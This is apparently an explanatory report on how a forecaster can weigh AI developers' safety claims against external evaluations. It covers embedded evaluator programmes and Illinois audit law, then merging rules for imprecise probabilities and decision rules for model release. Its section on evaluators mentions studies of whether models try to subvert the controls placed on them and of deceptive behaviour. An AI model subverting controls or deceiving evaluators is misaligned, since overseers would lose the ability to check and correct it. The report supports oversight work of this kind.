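In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed his company to admitting embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside a company with access similar to an employee's. Sam Altman of OpenAI promised to match this. Both companies had begun admitting them by late November, on different terms.

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that a team from METR had begun receiving employee-like access. According to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, the six researchers have company laptops, office space and tools roughly comparable to those of Anthropic's own risk assessors. METR is so far the only organization in the highest of Anthropic's three access tiers.

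On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four organisations: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a four-month project on whether models try to subvert the controls placed on them. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of OpenAI's own alignment tests, which look for behaviour such as deception. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that METR will examine OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, a stage of training based on trial and error.

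| Evaluator and company | Work | Publication |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Risks, incidents and safety practices, with employee-like access | Anthropic cannot block it but may remove narrow categories of information |
| SecureBio at Anthropic | Narrow reviews | Needs Anthropic's permission |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Subversion of controls; six people for four months | Two reports; OpenAI may redact confidential information but not findings merely because they are unfavourable |
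| Transluce at OpenAI | OpenAI's alignment tests, for six weeks | Will share its conclusions with the public |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | Analysis of models' internal workings during training | Mainly for OpenAI's researchers, with some findings made public |

Critics think OpenAI has offered less than Altman promised. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, told Boise State Public Radio that the evaluators' access is very narrow, that only two of the four seem able to talk to employees, and that none can read the company's internal messages (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for such work and that it expects to deepen the relationships. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomes the choice of organisations but agrees that the terms fall short of the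 pledge. He thinks Goodfire's part looks much like contract work for OpenAI.

Under the terms Mowshowitz quotes, Apollo Research may publish what it learns from employees only if it can establish the finding independently or OpenAI formally attests to it. A finding that rests on OpenAI's attestation is a self-report even though it appears in an external evaluation, so the forecaster should discount it as much as the developer's other self-reports. Apollo Research may disclose when OpenAI has refused an attestation and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions.

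If the arrangements work, they could provide evidence that the benchmark record lacks. An evaluator who sees unpublished results can detect selective disclosure. An evaluator who judges the same safety claims as the developer also creates matched pairs for those claims, so the weight no longer has to be estimated from science questions. But collecting seven or eight pairs would take years at the current pace, and because the arrangements are voluntary, the companies can still end them.

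### Audits required by law

Illinois has gone further by requiring annual independent audits of large developers' safety practices. The legislature had passed the requirement in Senate Bill 315 by June, according to Edinger (2026) in *Illinois’ Landmark AI Law Sets a New Standard for Oversight*, and Governor JB Pritzker has since signed the bill. The law's revenue threshold is $500 million a year, according to CBS News' *With new Democratic Congress incoming, Illinois Gov. JB Pritzker calls for federal*. Tam, in *United States*, writes that the law takes effect on 1 January 2027 and the audits begin in 2028.

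Tam describes these as compliance audits, which examine whether a company meets its obligations. They would not establish that a particular model is below a danger threshold, so they are better evidence about the developer's reliability weight than about S. If an audit confirmed that a developer runs its safety tests as it claims, a forecaster might raise the probability that the developer's accuracy extends to safety claims from 0.77 to 0.9. This would raise the developer's weight from 0.60 to 0.70 and narrow the interval for S from 0.57–0.97 to about 0.67–0.97. The Gujarat experiment suggests that this adjustment is justified only if the auditors do not depend on the developer for future work and someone rechecks a sample of their findings.

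Congress could still change the arrangement before the first audit. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) reports that the FRONTIER Act, a federal bill, would bar states from imposing new third-party auditing duties on developers. In November, Lori Trahan, one of its sponsors, proposed a version that would let more protective state laws stand. Neither version had become law by the end of that month.

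According to Fox 32 Chicago's *New Illinois laws in 2027*, the Illinois law also requires developers to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, or within 24 if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. These reports could provide some of the later checks that safety claims have lacked. An incident can show that an earlier claim was wrong, but a year without incidents doesn't confirm the claim, since a dangerous model may not have caused harm yet.

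## Combining the developer's report with external evaluations

Discounting leaves the forecaster with two intervals for S, 0.57 to 0.97 from the developer's report and 0.54 to 0.82 from the external evaluation. A forecast usually needs a single interval, and the choice of merging rule greatly affects the result. Across five common rules, the lower probability of S ranges from 0.54 to 0.776 and the upper probability from 0.82 to 0.993.

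Part of this variation arises because the rules have different purposes. Karlsson and colleagues distinguish aggregation from combination. Aggregation is meant to find common ground, so aggregating two identical opinions gives the same opinion. Combination treats each opinion as separate evidence, so two sources that agree support a claim more strongly than either does alone. In one of their examples, one source gives three outcomes probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, and another gives them 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1. Averaging would give the first outcome a probability between 0.7 and 0.8, but combining the two as independent evidence raises it to about 0.95.

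### Five rules

The intersection contains only the probabilities in both intervals. It runs from the larger of the two lower ends, 0.57, to the smaller of the two upper ends, 0.82. Troffaes (2006), in *Generalising the Conjunction Rule for Aggregating Conflicting Expert Opinions*, explains the rule through bets. A forecaster trusts a source if they would accept every bet that the source would accept, and the intersection is the most cautious opinion they can hold while trusting every source. The rule therefore assumes that both intervals are right, though not that the evidence behind them is independent. Assuming that both are right is less demanding after discounting, which has already allowed for the chance that a report is worthless.

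The convex hull is the smallest interval that covers both sources' intervals, from 0.54 to 0.97. It requires only one of the sources to be right. Each source would accept every bet that the forecaster accepts, rather than the reverse. Each new source can only narrow the intersection, but Troffaes points out that it can only widen the hull, and that the hull is at least as imprecise as the vaguest source.

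An equal average takes the midpoint of the two lower ends and the midpoint of the two upper ends:

lower: (0.57 + 0.54) / 2 = 0.555

upper: (0.97 + 0.82) / 2 = 0.895

This amounts to tossing a coin to decide which source to follow. It does not require the sources to have independent evidence or both to be correct, but it does not increase confidence when they agree.

Dempster's rule combines the two mass functions. The forecaster multiplies each of the developer's masses by each of the evaluator's and assigns each product to the answers that both masses allow.

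| | Evaluator "yes" (0.54) | Evaluator "no" (0.18) | Evaluator "either" (0.28) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer "yes" (0.57) | 0.3078 to "yes" | 0.1026 contradictory | 0.1596 to "yes" |
| Developer "no" (0.03) | 0.0162 contradictory | 0.0054 to "no" | 0.0084 to "no" |
| Developer "either" (0.40) | 0.2160 to "yes" | 0.0720 to "no" | 0.1120 to "either" |

The totals are 0.6834 for "yes", 0.0858 for "no", 0.1120 for "either" and 0.1188 for contradictions. The forecaster discards the contradictions and divides the rest by 1 − 0.1188 = 0.8812, so that the masses again add up to 1:

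lower: 0.6834 / 0.8812 = 0.776

upper: (0.6834 + 0.1120) / 0.8812 = 0.903

The rule assumes that the two reports rest on separate evidence and that one source failing doesn't make the other more likely to fail. The mass on "either" covers the cases where one or both sources have failed, so the rule doesn't assume that both are working.

The robust Bayesian product takes one probability from each interval, x and y, and combines them as

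xy / (xy + (1 − x)(1 − y))

The two lower ends give 0.3078 / (0.3078 + 0.1978) = 0.609, and the two upper ends give 0.7954 / (0.7954 + 0.0054) = 0.993. Karlsson and colleagues derive the formula from Bayes' rule by assuming that the sources' evidence is independent given whether S is true, and that each source started from even odds.

The result depends on the assumption about starting odds. If both sources had started from a shared prior of 0.7, the product would count that prior twice. Dividing it out once, as in the formula that Benavoli and Antonucci start from, would reduce the lower bound from 0.609 to 0.40.

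| Rule | Interval for S | Sources that must be right | Needs independent evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intersection | 0.57 to 0.82 | Both | No |
| Convex hull | 0.54 to 0.97 | At least one | No |
| Equal average | 0.555 to 0.895 | No fixed number | No |
| Dempster's rule | 0.776 to 0.903 | No fixed number | Yes |
| Robust Bayesian product | 0.609 to 0.993 | Both | Yes |

Only the last two rules can give a lower probability above both 0.57 and 0.54. They do so because both sources favour S and the rules count each source as separate evidence.

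### A source with no reliability

A source with a reliability weight of 0 gives the forecaster no information, so adding it should change nothing. Suppose the developer's weight is 0 and the evaluator's interval is still 0.54 to 0.82. The table shows the merged results when the forecaster replaces the developer's report with either complete ignorance or an even split.

| Rule | Complete ignorance replaces the report | An even split replaces the report |
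|---|---|---|
| Intersection | 0.54 to 0.82 | Empty |
| Convex hull | 0 to 1 | 0.50 to 0.82 |
| Equal average | 0.27 to 0.91 | 0.52 to 0.66 |
| Dempster's rule | 0.54 to 0.82 | 0.641 |
| Robust Bayesian product | 0 to 1 | 0.54 to 0.82 |

If the developer's report expresses complete ignorance, the intersection and Dempster's rule both return the evaluator's interval unchanged, because the interval from 0 to 1 excludes no probability and a mass function with all its mass on "either" doesn't conflict with the evaluator's. The average still gives the report half the weight, so the interval widens. The hull covers every probability from 0 to 1, because it allows for the possibility that only the report is right.

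The product also gives complete ignorance, for the same reason that evidence cannot narrow a vacuous prior. It multiplies the odds from the two sources, and odds of 0 stay at 0 whatever the other source's odds are, so adding ten more evaluators would not narrow the interval.

Karlsson and colleagues avoid this by discounting towards the uniform distribution, which for S means even odds. Multiplying by even odds leaves the other source's opinion unchanged, so even odds have the same role in the product as complete ignorance has in Dempster's rule. They add that moving towards even odds is not a bias if the product is then taken, but would be one in an aggregation rule. The right-hand column supports this. The average drops to between 0.52 and 0.66, and under intersection there is a conflict with a source that has no information. Dempster's rule turns the evaluator's interval into a single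 number, because an even split puts no mass on "either".

The forecaster therefore has to choose the discounting step and the merging rule together. If the forecaster discounts both sources in the running example towards an even split, the developer's report becomes 0.77 and the evaluator's becomes 0.59 to 0.77. Their product is 0.828 to 0.918, a much narrower range than the 0.609 to 0.993 from discounting towards ignorance.

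The mismatch can cause problems even when the weights are well above 0. In another example from Karlsson and colleagues, a source that is nearly certain of one of three outcomes is combined with a source that is almost completely ignorant, and the average width of the product's intervals is close to 1. Discounting the ignorant source towards the uniform distribution, with weights of 0.75 to 0.80, reduces the average width to 0.56.

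When averaging the reports, the forecaster can exclude a worthless source by using the reliability weights as shares of the average instead of discounting. A source with a weight of 0 then drops out. In the running example, the weights rescale to 0.4 and 0.6, and averaging the original reports gives an interval of 0.74 to 0.86. But shares express only relative reliability, so the same reports from two nearly worthless sources with weights of 0.06 and 0.09 would produce the same interval. For the hull, neither kind of discounting helps, and the forecaster has to leave out the worthless source.

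### When the sources conflict

Now suppose the evaluator gives S a probability of exactly 0.30 instead of 0.60 to 0.80. At a weight of 0.9, this becomes an interval of 0.27 to 0.37, with a mass of 0.27 on "yes", 0.63 on "no" and 0.10 on "either". The developer's interval is still 0.57 to 0.97.

| Rule | Evaluator reports 0.60 to 0.80 | Evaluator reports 0.30 |
|---|---|---|
| Intersection | 0.57 to 0.82 | Empty |
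| Convex hull | 0.54 to 0.97 | 0.27 to 0.97 |
| Equal average | 0.555 to 0.895 | 0.42 to 0.67 |
| Dempster's rule | 0.776 to 0.903 | 0.504 to 0.567 |
| Robust Bayesian product | 0.609 to 0.993 | 0.329 to 0.950 |

The hull shows the conflict as a very wide interval, whereas Dempster's rule gives a narrow one. The products come to 0.3189 for "yes", 0.2739 for "no", 0.04 for "either" and 0.3672 for contradictions. Removing the contradictions and dividing by the remaining 0.6328 gives an interval of 0.504 to 0.567. Its width is 0.063, half of what it was when the sources roughly agreed. With exact reports, "either" gets mass only when neither source is working, which has a probability of 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.04. Disagreement affects this mass only through the final division, so the width is a poor measure of how far apart the sources are.

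The narrow interval is also sensitive to the developer's weight. If that weight were 0.7 instead of 0.6, Dempster's rule would give 0.572 to 0.625, which does not overlap the original result. A forecaster who allowed any weight from 0.5 to 0.7 would need the whole range from 0.448 to 0.625. For a single discounted report, only the lowest possible weight matters, but when reports are combined with Dempster's rule, the higher weights matter too.

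Discarding the contradictions also changes the weights on the two sources, though the result doesn't show this. Both sources work with probability 0.6 × 0.9 = 0.54. When both work, their reports are compatible with probability 0.95 × 0.30 + 0.05 × 0.70 = 0.32, so the probability of this case falls to 0.54 × 0.32 = 0.173. The other cases keep their probabilities of 0.06 for only the developer working, 0.36 for only the evaluator, and 0.04 for neither. After dividing by the total of the four cases, 0.6328, the developer's chance of working is 0.37 instead of 0.60, and the evaluator's is 0.84 instead of 0.90. The result of 0.504 to 0.567 is reasonable only if one accepts these new weights.

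### Zadeh's objection

The best-known objection to Dempster's rule is Lotfi Zadeh's example of two doctors who examine the same patient. One gives meningitis a probability of 0.99, the other gives contusion 0.99, and each gives a brain tumour 0.01. The rule multiplies their probabilities and discards the products for conflicting diagnoses, which add up to 0.9999. Only the product for a tumour remains, 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001, and the rule divides it by itself to rescale the total to 1, which makes the tumour certain. Zadeh found this result absurd because both doctors consider a tumour very unlikely.

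One reply is that the conclusion follows from the premises, since each doctor completely rules out the other's main diagnosis. Benavoli and Antonucci note that an ordinary Bayesian calculation gives the same answer. On this view, the mistake is treating the doctors as infallible.

Benavoli and Antonucci credit Rolf Haenni with showing that the paradox disappears once the doctors are not fully reliable. If the forecaster discounts each doctor only slightly, at a weight of 0.99, before applying Dempster's rule, the probability of a tumour falls from 1 to between 0.015 and 0.020, and the probabilities of meningitis and contusion are each about 0.49. At a weight of 0.8, the tumour's probability is between 0.009 and 0.120. This is a good defence of the rule for anyone who discounts first, as the forecaster in the running example does.

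Other authors kept the multiplication but changed what happens to the contradictory products. *Combining partially independent belief functions* (Chebbah, Martin and Ben Yaghlane, 2015) describes the main alternatives. Philippe Smets left the contradictory products on the empty set, where they stay visible. Ronald Yager moved them to the set of all possibilities, which treats contradiction as ignorance. Didier Dubois and Henri Prade moved each one to the set of answers that either source supported.

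For Zadeh's doctors, Yager's rule gives the tumour an interval of 0.0001 to 1, while Dubois and Prade's keeps it below 0.02 because it assigns most of the mass to "meningitis or contusion". For a yes-or-no claim, the two rules give the same result. In the conflict between developer and evaluator, they give S an interval of 0.319 to 0.726, which reflects the disagreement more accurately than 0.504 to 0.567. However, neither rule is associative, so with three or more sources the result can depend on the order of merging.

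The remaining part of Zadeh's objection is that the final division hides how much mass the forecaster discarded. A forecaster who uses Dempster's rule should therefore publish the discarded mass beside the interval. It is 0.12 in the running example and 0.37 in the sharp conflict. Some mass is normally discarded even without disagreement. Chebbah and colleagues observe that this usually happens when an opinion is combined with itself, and combining two copies of the developer's discounted report discards 0.03.

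### Returning to the weights

If the intersection is empty, the forecaster cannot trust both discounted opinions. Trusting the developer's would mean being willing to pay up to 0.57 for a ticket that pays 1 if S is true, and trusting the evaluator's would mean being willing to sell the same ticket for as little as 0.37. Someone who did both at those prices would lose 0.20 whether or not S is true. Troffaes concludes that, in general, conflict proves that at least one source is untrustworthy but does not show which.

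The forecaster should then recheck the inputs before choosing a rule that smooths over the conflict. The forecaster should first check that both reports concern the same claim, because a difference in model version or computing budget can produce a conflict even when both sources are reliable. If the claim is the same, the forecaster should reconsider the weights. The two intervals would touch if the developer's weight were 0.39 instead of 0.60, or if the evaluator's were 0.61 instead of 0.90. If the evidence about the sources supports neither correction, the hull of 0.27 to 0.97 is the defensible answer, since it requires only one of the sources to be right.

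Troffaes rejects automatically using the intersection when it exists and the hull when it doesn't, because this rule is unstable. If the evaluator reported 0.53, its discounted interval would be 0.477 to 0.577, and the intersection with the developer's would be 0.570 to 0.577. If it reported 0.52, the intersection would be empty and the hull would run from 0.468 to 0.97. A change of one percentage point in one report would widen the result from less than 0.01 to about 0.50.

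Destercke and Antoine, in *Combining imprecise probability masses with maximal coherent subsets*, describe another automatic repair, which weakens all the conflicting opinions by the same factor until they just meet. In the example, the factor is 5/6, so the weights fall to 0.50 and 0.75 and the intervals meet at exactly 0.475. This result looks precise only because the procedure stops as soon as the intervals touch. Nothing about the developer or the evaluator justified reducing both weights equally.

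Their main proposal is more useful, though it needs at least three sources. It sorts the sources into the largest consistent groups, takes the intersection within each group, and then combines the results using their hull or a weighted average. Suppose a second evaluator's discounted interval is 0.35 to 0.60. It overlaps the developer's interval between 0.57 and 0.60 and the first evaluator's between 0.35 and 0.37. The hull of these overlaps is 0.35 to 0.60, while the hull of all three original intervals is 0.27 to 0.97.

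Destercke and Antoine tested the method on collections of decision trees that classify data. With ten trees on the Satimage dataset, the version that takes a hull of up to five groups gave an answer that included the right class 98% of the time, compared with 88% for a simple vote among the trees. But its answer often listed several classes, and when limited to one, it was right only 81% of the time. They concluded that the hull of the groups can quickly become uninformative, and suggested limiting the number of groups or using a weighted average.

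### Sources that share evidence

A second report adds little if it repeats the first. Suppose the forecaster mistakes a copy of the developer's report for a second source and merges the two discounted intervals, each 0.57 to 0.97. The intersection, the hull and the average all leave the interval unchanged. Dempster's rule and the product rule treat the copy as corroboration. Dempster's rule raises the lower probability to 0.81, and with five copies it would reach 0.98. The product of two copies gives 0.637 to 0.999.

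Chebbah and colleagues count two sources as independent only if they hold different bodies of evidence and do not communicate. Many external evaluators rely on access, tools or data from the developer, so they fail at least one of these conditions. Their judgements should not count as independent evidence on any point where they rest on what the developer supplied.

A worked case shows how much this matters. Suppose that both reports rest on the developer's data, and that the developer's 0.4 chance of being unreliable is simply the chance that these data are bad. The evaluator's weight of 0.9 is then the chance that its own work is sound if the data are good. With probability 0.4, neither report is worth anything. With probability 0.6, the data are good, so the developer's 0.95 counts in full and the forecaster merges it with the evaluator's discounted opinion:

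"yes": 0.6 × 0.95 × (0.54 + 0.28) = 0.4674

"no": 0.6 × 0.05 × (0.18 + 0.28) = 0.0138

"either": 0.40

The remaining 0.1188 is contradictory. Dividing by 1 − 0.1188 = 0.8812 gives S an interval of 0.530 to 0.984, compared with 0.776 to 0.903 for independent sources. The lower probability is below the developer's 0.57 because the evaluator's doubts about S now count against the data that both of them used.

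If the forecaster cannot say what the sources share, a more general tool is the cautious rule, which Thierry Denœux designed for sources that may overlap. The rule splits each opinion into a piece of evidence for "yes" and a piece for "no". The strength of the evidence for an answer is

mass on the answer / (mass on the answer + mass on "either")

The evidence for "yes" has a strength of 0.57/0.97 = 0.59 from the developer and 0.54/0.82 = 0.66 from the evaluator. For "no", the strengths are 0.07 and 0.39. The forecaster keeps only the stronger piece of evidence for each answer and combines the two pieces by Dempster's rule. Because the evaluator's evidence is stronger for both answers, the result is the evaluator's own interval, 0.54 to 0.82. The developer's evidence therefore doesn't change the result if it may already be part of the evaluator's.

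Most real cases lie between full independence and full overlap. Chebbah and colleagues propose a rule that moves from multiplication to the cautious rule as the measured dependence between the sources grows. They measure dependence by grouping each source's past opinions into clusters and comparing the two sets of clusters. This requires many opinions from both sources on the same questions, such as two doctors' diagnoses of the same patients. Developers and evaluators have published far too few judgements about danger thresholds to use this method. The forecaster can still calculate both extremes and see whether the difference would change the decision. In the running example, the range is 0.776 to 0.903 under full independence and 0.54 to 0.82 under full overlap.

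If the evaluator documents its work, a better approach is to split its report by the source of each finding. Findings from the evaluator's own tests can keep the weight of 0.9 and count as separate evidence. Findings that depend on the developer's figures belong with the self-report and should carry the developer's weight.

### What the axioms require

Philosophers and statisticians also judge merging rules by general principles, called axioms. In *Opinion Pooling*, Elkin and Pettigrew (2025) survey the results for groups in which each member has an exact probability function. The table gives their verdicts on four axioms. In geometric pooling, the forecaster raises each member's probability to the power of that member's share, multiplies the results together, and rescales the products so that they add up to 1. The rule in the last row keeps the members' functions as a set, without adding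 the averages between them.

| Rule | Keeps an opinion that all members share in full | Stays within the members' range | Gives the same result if updating comes before or after merging | Keeps shared judgements of irrelevance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted average | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Geometric pooling | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Convex hull | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Set of the original functions | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

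An average passes the tests it otherwise fails only when one member gets all the weight. In *Probabilistic Opinion Pooling with Imprecise Probabilities*, Stewart and Ojea Quintana take such results as a reason to question the usual assumption that a group's opinion must be a single probability function. They show that the convex hull of the members' probability functions satisfies several central axioms that, except in trivial cases, no standard rule with a single output satisfies together.

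The updating axiom, called external Bayesianity, requires that combining sources before updating on new evidence give the same result as combining them afterwards. Suppose that two sources give a claim probabilities of 0.2 and 0.8, and both then learn of a test result that is four times as likely if the claim is true as if it is false. Averaging first gives 0.5, which the test result raises to 0.80. Updating first gives 0.50 and 0.94, which average to 0.72, so averaging violates the axiom. The hull, which is the interval between the two sources' probabilities, is 0.50 to 0.94 in either order.

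Elkin and Pettigrew doubt that a violation is always a fault. They imagine two equally expert racegoers, one who thought it very likely that a certain horse won yesterday and one who thought it very unlikely. When the newspaper reports that the horse won, the first racegoer deserves more weight. An average with fixed weights doesn't reflect this, and adjusting the weights in proportion to how well each person predicted the evidence removes the discrepancy. A forecaster who keeps revising estimates of developers' reliability has good reason to prefer adjustable weights.

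Keith Lehrer and Carl Wagner argued in 1983 that breaking the axiom about irrelevance hardly matters. Elkin and Wheeler, in *Resolving Peer Disagreements Through Imprecise Probabilities*, defend the axiom with an example. Two meteorologists assign probabilities of 0.40 and 0.55 to rain tomorrow, and 0.2 and 0.6 respectively to a biased coin landing heads today. Both are sure that the coin has no bearing on the weather. Averaging their probabilities gives 0.475 for rain, 0.4 for heads and 0.205 for both, but if rain and heads were independent, the probability of both would be 0.19. Someone who adopted the average would raise their probability of rain to 0.51 on seeing heads, and should be willing to pay to learn how the coin landed. Elkin and Wheeler call this absurd. The convex hull has the same defect because it contains the average, so they prefer the set containing only the two meteorologists'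 probability functions.

They also describe a case where two people should not keep the judgement they share. Two urns have the same majority colour, either red or white, and each holds 99 balls of that colour and one of the other. One person is sure that the majority is red and the other is sure that it is white, so each thinks a draw from one urn is irrelevant to the other urn. Once the two people discover that they disagree, a red ball from the first urn is strong evidence about the second, because the person who said red is then probably right.

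Reports on AI systems are often more like the urn example than the coin example. Suppose the developer assigns a probability of 0.95 each to S and an unrelated safety claim. An evaluator assigns 0.70 to each, the midpoint of its interval in the running example, and both consider the claims independent. The average probability for the second claim is 0.825. If S turns out to be false, that average drops to 0.74. This is reasonable because the developer was badly wrong about S, so its other claims deserve less trust.

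A combined probability also should not have to stay within the range of the sources' opinions when the sources have different evidence. Elkin and Pettigrew discuss a doctor who is 97% confident about a dose and learns that an equally qualified colleague is 96% confident. On one view, the doctor should become more than 97% confident. Elkin and Wheeler reject this for peers who have the same evidence, but Elkin and Pettigrew find the case for leaving the range stronger when people have private information. A developer has internal records and an independent evaluator has its own tests, so a result such as the product's 0.993 does not count against a rule merely because it exceeds both upper probabilities. Anyone objecting to that result would have to argue that the evidence overlaps.

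Elkin and Pettigrew's main criticism of the set-based rules is that they give an extremist too much influence. An expert who knows that the group will use the hull can submit a probability near 0 or 1 and make the group's opinion almost vacuous. In the running example, a third source that gave S a probability of 0.01 would stretch the hull from 0.54–0.97 to 0.01–0.97. Discounting the source makes this worse, since a weight of 0.1 would lower the bottom to 0.001. The forecaster's only remedy is to exclude the source, and Elkin and Pettigrew worry that exclusion could end with one member dictating the result. A forecaster can limit that danger by setting a minimum reliability weight for inclusion before seeing any of the reports.

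## Using the interval to forecast and decide

Suppose that a regulator has to decide whether to allow the release of the model in the running example. Release gains 10 units if S is true and loses 100 if it is false, while holding the model back gains and loses nothing. If S has probability p, the expected utility of release, meaning the average of its outcomes weighted by their probabilities, is

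10p − 100(1 − p) = 110p − 100

This is positive only if p is above 100/110, or about 0.909. A regulator with an exact probability can compare it with 0.909, but one with an interval also needs a decision rule.

### Three decision rules

Under maximality, the rule Peter Walley favoured, the regulator rejects an option only if a single other option has a higher expected utility under every probability function in the credal set. Under E-admissibility, which Isaac Levi proposed, the regulator keeps an option only if it has the highest expected utility under at least one function in the set. Under maximin expected utility, the regulator picks the option whose lowest expected utility across the set is highest.

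| Merging rule | Interval for S | Expected utility of release | Maximality and E-admissibility | Maximin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intersection | 0.57 to 0.82 | −37 to −10 | Hold | Hold |
| Equal average | 0.555 to 0.895 | −39 to −2 | Hold | Hold |
| Dempster's rule | 0.776 to 0.903 | −15 to −1 | Hold | Hold |
| Convex hull | 0.54 to 0.97 | −41 to 7 | Open | Hold |
| Robust Bayesian product | 0.609 to 0.993 | −33 to 9 | Open | Hold |

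Maximality and E-admissibility always agree when there are only two options, but they can differ when there are three. Suppose the regulator could also allow a limited release, which gains 2 if S is true and loses 25 if it is false. Limited release beats holding only when p is above 0.926, where full release is better still. It beats full release only when p is below 0.904, where holding is better. E-admissibility therefore rejects limited release, because it is never the best option. Maximality keeps it, because neither alternative beats it across the hull's whole interval. E-admissibility seems the better rule here, since no probability in the set would justify choosing the limited release.

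Maximin always settles the choice in this example, but it uses only the lower end of the interval, so a regulator who follows it treats 0.54 to 0.97 exactly like a firm probability of 0.54. If the developer's report were the only evidence, its reliability weight would have to be at least 0.957 before maximin allowed release. That burden of proof is defensible when holding back is safe, but the evidence alone doesn't require it, so the regulator should adopt it openly as a policy of caution.

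Richard Jeffrey, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, thought decision theory was silent when some probability functions in the set rank the options one way and some another. Peter Gärdenfors and Nils-Eric Sahlin instead gave each function a degree of reliability. The decision-maker sets a threshold that suits the circumstances and ignores any function below it. A rough equivalent here would be to require every source to have a weight of at least 0.8. That would exclude the developer and leave the evaluator's range of 0.54 to 0.82, so the regulator would hold. The regulator should set the threshold before seeing the reports, since it could otherwise choose one that excludes an unwelcome report.

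### Choosing the next test

When the interval leaves a choice open, the regulator has a reason to look for more evidence. To decide whether a test is worth buying, the regulator can recalculate the interval for each possible result. If every result would lead to the same decision, the test has no value for that decision.

Under the hull, an audit of the developer's reliability could not settle whether to release or hold. At weight r, the upper end of the developer's interval is 1 − 0.05r, which is never below 0.95 and so always too high to settle on holding. The hull also contains the evaluator's lower end of 0.54 however reliable the developer is, and that is too low to settle on release.

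The same audit could matter a lot to a regulator who uses Dempster's rule. With the evaluator's weight fixed at 0.9, the decision depends on the developer's weight as follows.

| Developer's weight | Decision under Dempster's rule |
|---|---|
| Below about 0.64 | Hold |
| About 0.64 to 0.88 | Open |
| Above about 0.88 | Release |

The developer's current weight of 0.6 is close to the first boundary, so a compliance audit that raised it to 0.7 would reopen a decision that now looks settled.

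A direct test of S can settle the choice under the hull. Suppose that every safe model passes the test and a dangerous model passes one time in 19, and that these rates are well established. A failure would show that the model is dangerous. A pass would raise the lower end of the interval from 0.54 to 0.957, so release would be the better option under every function in the set. Whatever value in the interval is right, the regulator would gain at least 2.8 units by testing first, so it should buy the test if it costs less than that. If dangerous models passed half the time, a pass would raise the lower end only to 0.70, which would not settle the choice.

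### Reporting a single number

Forecasting platforms usually ask for one probability and score it once the answer is known. An interval would be more informative, but platforms can't score it in quite the same way. A score is strictly proper if forecasters always expect to do worse by reporting anything other than their real opinion. The Brier score is strictly proper for exact probabilities. Seidenfeld, Schervish and Kadane proved in *Forecasting with Imprecise Probabilities* (2012) that no score that is a single real number is strictly proper for imprecise probabilities.

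The Brier score shows where the difficulty lies. An exact forecast of x has a penalty of (1 − x)² if the claim is true and x² if it is false. As x runs from 0 to 1, these pairs of penalties form a curve. A scoring rule for intervals must also give each interval a pair of penalties, and there are only three places to put it:

- If the pair is on the curve, the interval scores exactly the same as some single number, so a forecaster has no reason to prefer it.
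- If the pair is above the curve, some single number has lower penalties whether the claim is true or false.
- If the pair is below the curve, the interval beats some single number either way, so a forecaster who holds that exact credence should misreport it as an interval.

Seidenfeld and colleagues address this problem with a series of scores, in which the later ones only break ties. This works for forecasters who follow certain decision rules, including maximin. Mayo-Wilson and Wheeler, in *Scoring Imprecise Credences* (2016), would instead relax the requirement, letting other reports look as good to the forecaster as the honest one. Neither proposal helps a forecaster who must report a single number.

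The forecaster therefore has to pick a number, and the choice depends on what they want to guard against. They might want to limit the shortfall, which is how much worse the expected score is than it would have been with the right number from the interval, or they might want the best score in the worst case.

| Aim | Number reported for 0.54 to 0.97 |
|---|---|
| Smallest possible shortfall, Brier score | 0.755 (the midpoint) |
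| Smallest possible shortfall, logarithmic score | 0.78 |
| Best worst-case expected score, either rule | 0.54 |

The last method always picks the value closest to 0.5. For an unlikely disaster, this is the top of the range. *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, an essay on forecasts of human extinction, reaches the same conclusion for forecasters who have only a range and are graded by the logarithmic score. That score gives an infinite penalty to a forecaster who assigns probability 0 to something that happens.

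Someone who reports the top of a range for rare risks may overstate them many times over and still have an excellent track record. The essay compares a perfect forecaster with one who is equally good except that they never give a probability below 1%. It would take on the order of a hundred million forecasts under the logarithmic score, or a trillion under the Brier score, to be 95% sure that the perfect forecaster scored better.

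A forecaster with relevant background knowledge can do better than any of these methods by estimating q, the probability of S if the report is worthless. For the developer's report alone, a q of 0.6 gives 0.57 + 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.81, and readers can dispute the 0.6. Without such knowledge, the midpoint is a reasonable convention. It would be a poor basis for the release decision, though, because at 0.755 holding looks clearly right, while the hull leaves the choice open.

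### Evidence that widens the interval

Learning the answer to some questions makes a credal set less precise, whatever the answer is. This effect is called dilation, and Roger White's painted coin is an example. Pelessoni and Vicig prove in *Conditioning and Dilation with Coherent Nearly-Linear Models* that dilation always occurs in a discounted report when the forecaster updates on something the source considers irrelevant to the claim.

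Suppose that someone tosses a fair coin after the developer has reported its 0.95, and that the developer regards the toss as unrelated to S. If the forecaster updates every function in the discounted set on "heads", the interval for S changes from 0.57–0.97 to

lower end: 0.6 × 0.95 × 0.5 / (0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4) = 0.41

upper end: (0.6 × 0.95 × 0.5 + 0.4) / (0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4) = 0.98

The interval is the same after "tails". The vacuous prior contains probability functions that link the coin to S in every possible way, so either result raises the probability of S under some functions and lowers it under others. Pelessoni and Vicig's theorem covers all vertical barrier models, so replacing the vacuous prior with the total variation or pari-mutuel model doesn't prevent dilation.

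Dilation can also lead to odd decisions. Suppose the forecaster follows maximin and can buy a ticket for 0.50 that pays 1 if S is true. Before the toss, the lower probability is 0.57, so the ticket is worth buying. After the toss, whichever side came up, the lower probability is 0.41, so the forecaster declines the ticket. A forecaster who foresaw this would pay to avoid hearing the result of an irrelevant coin toss.

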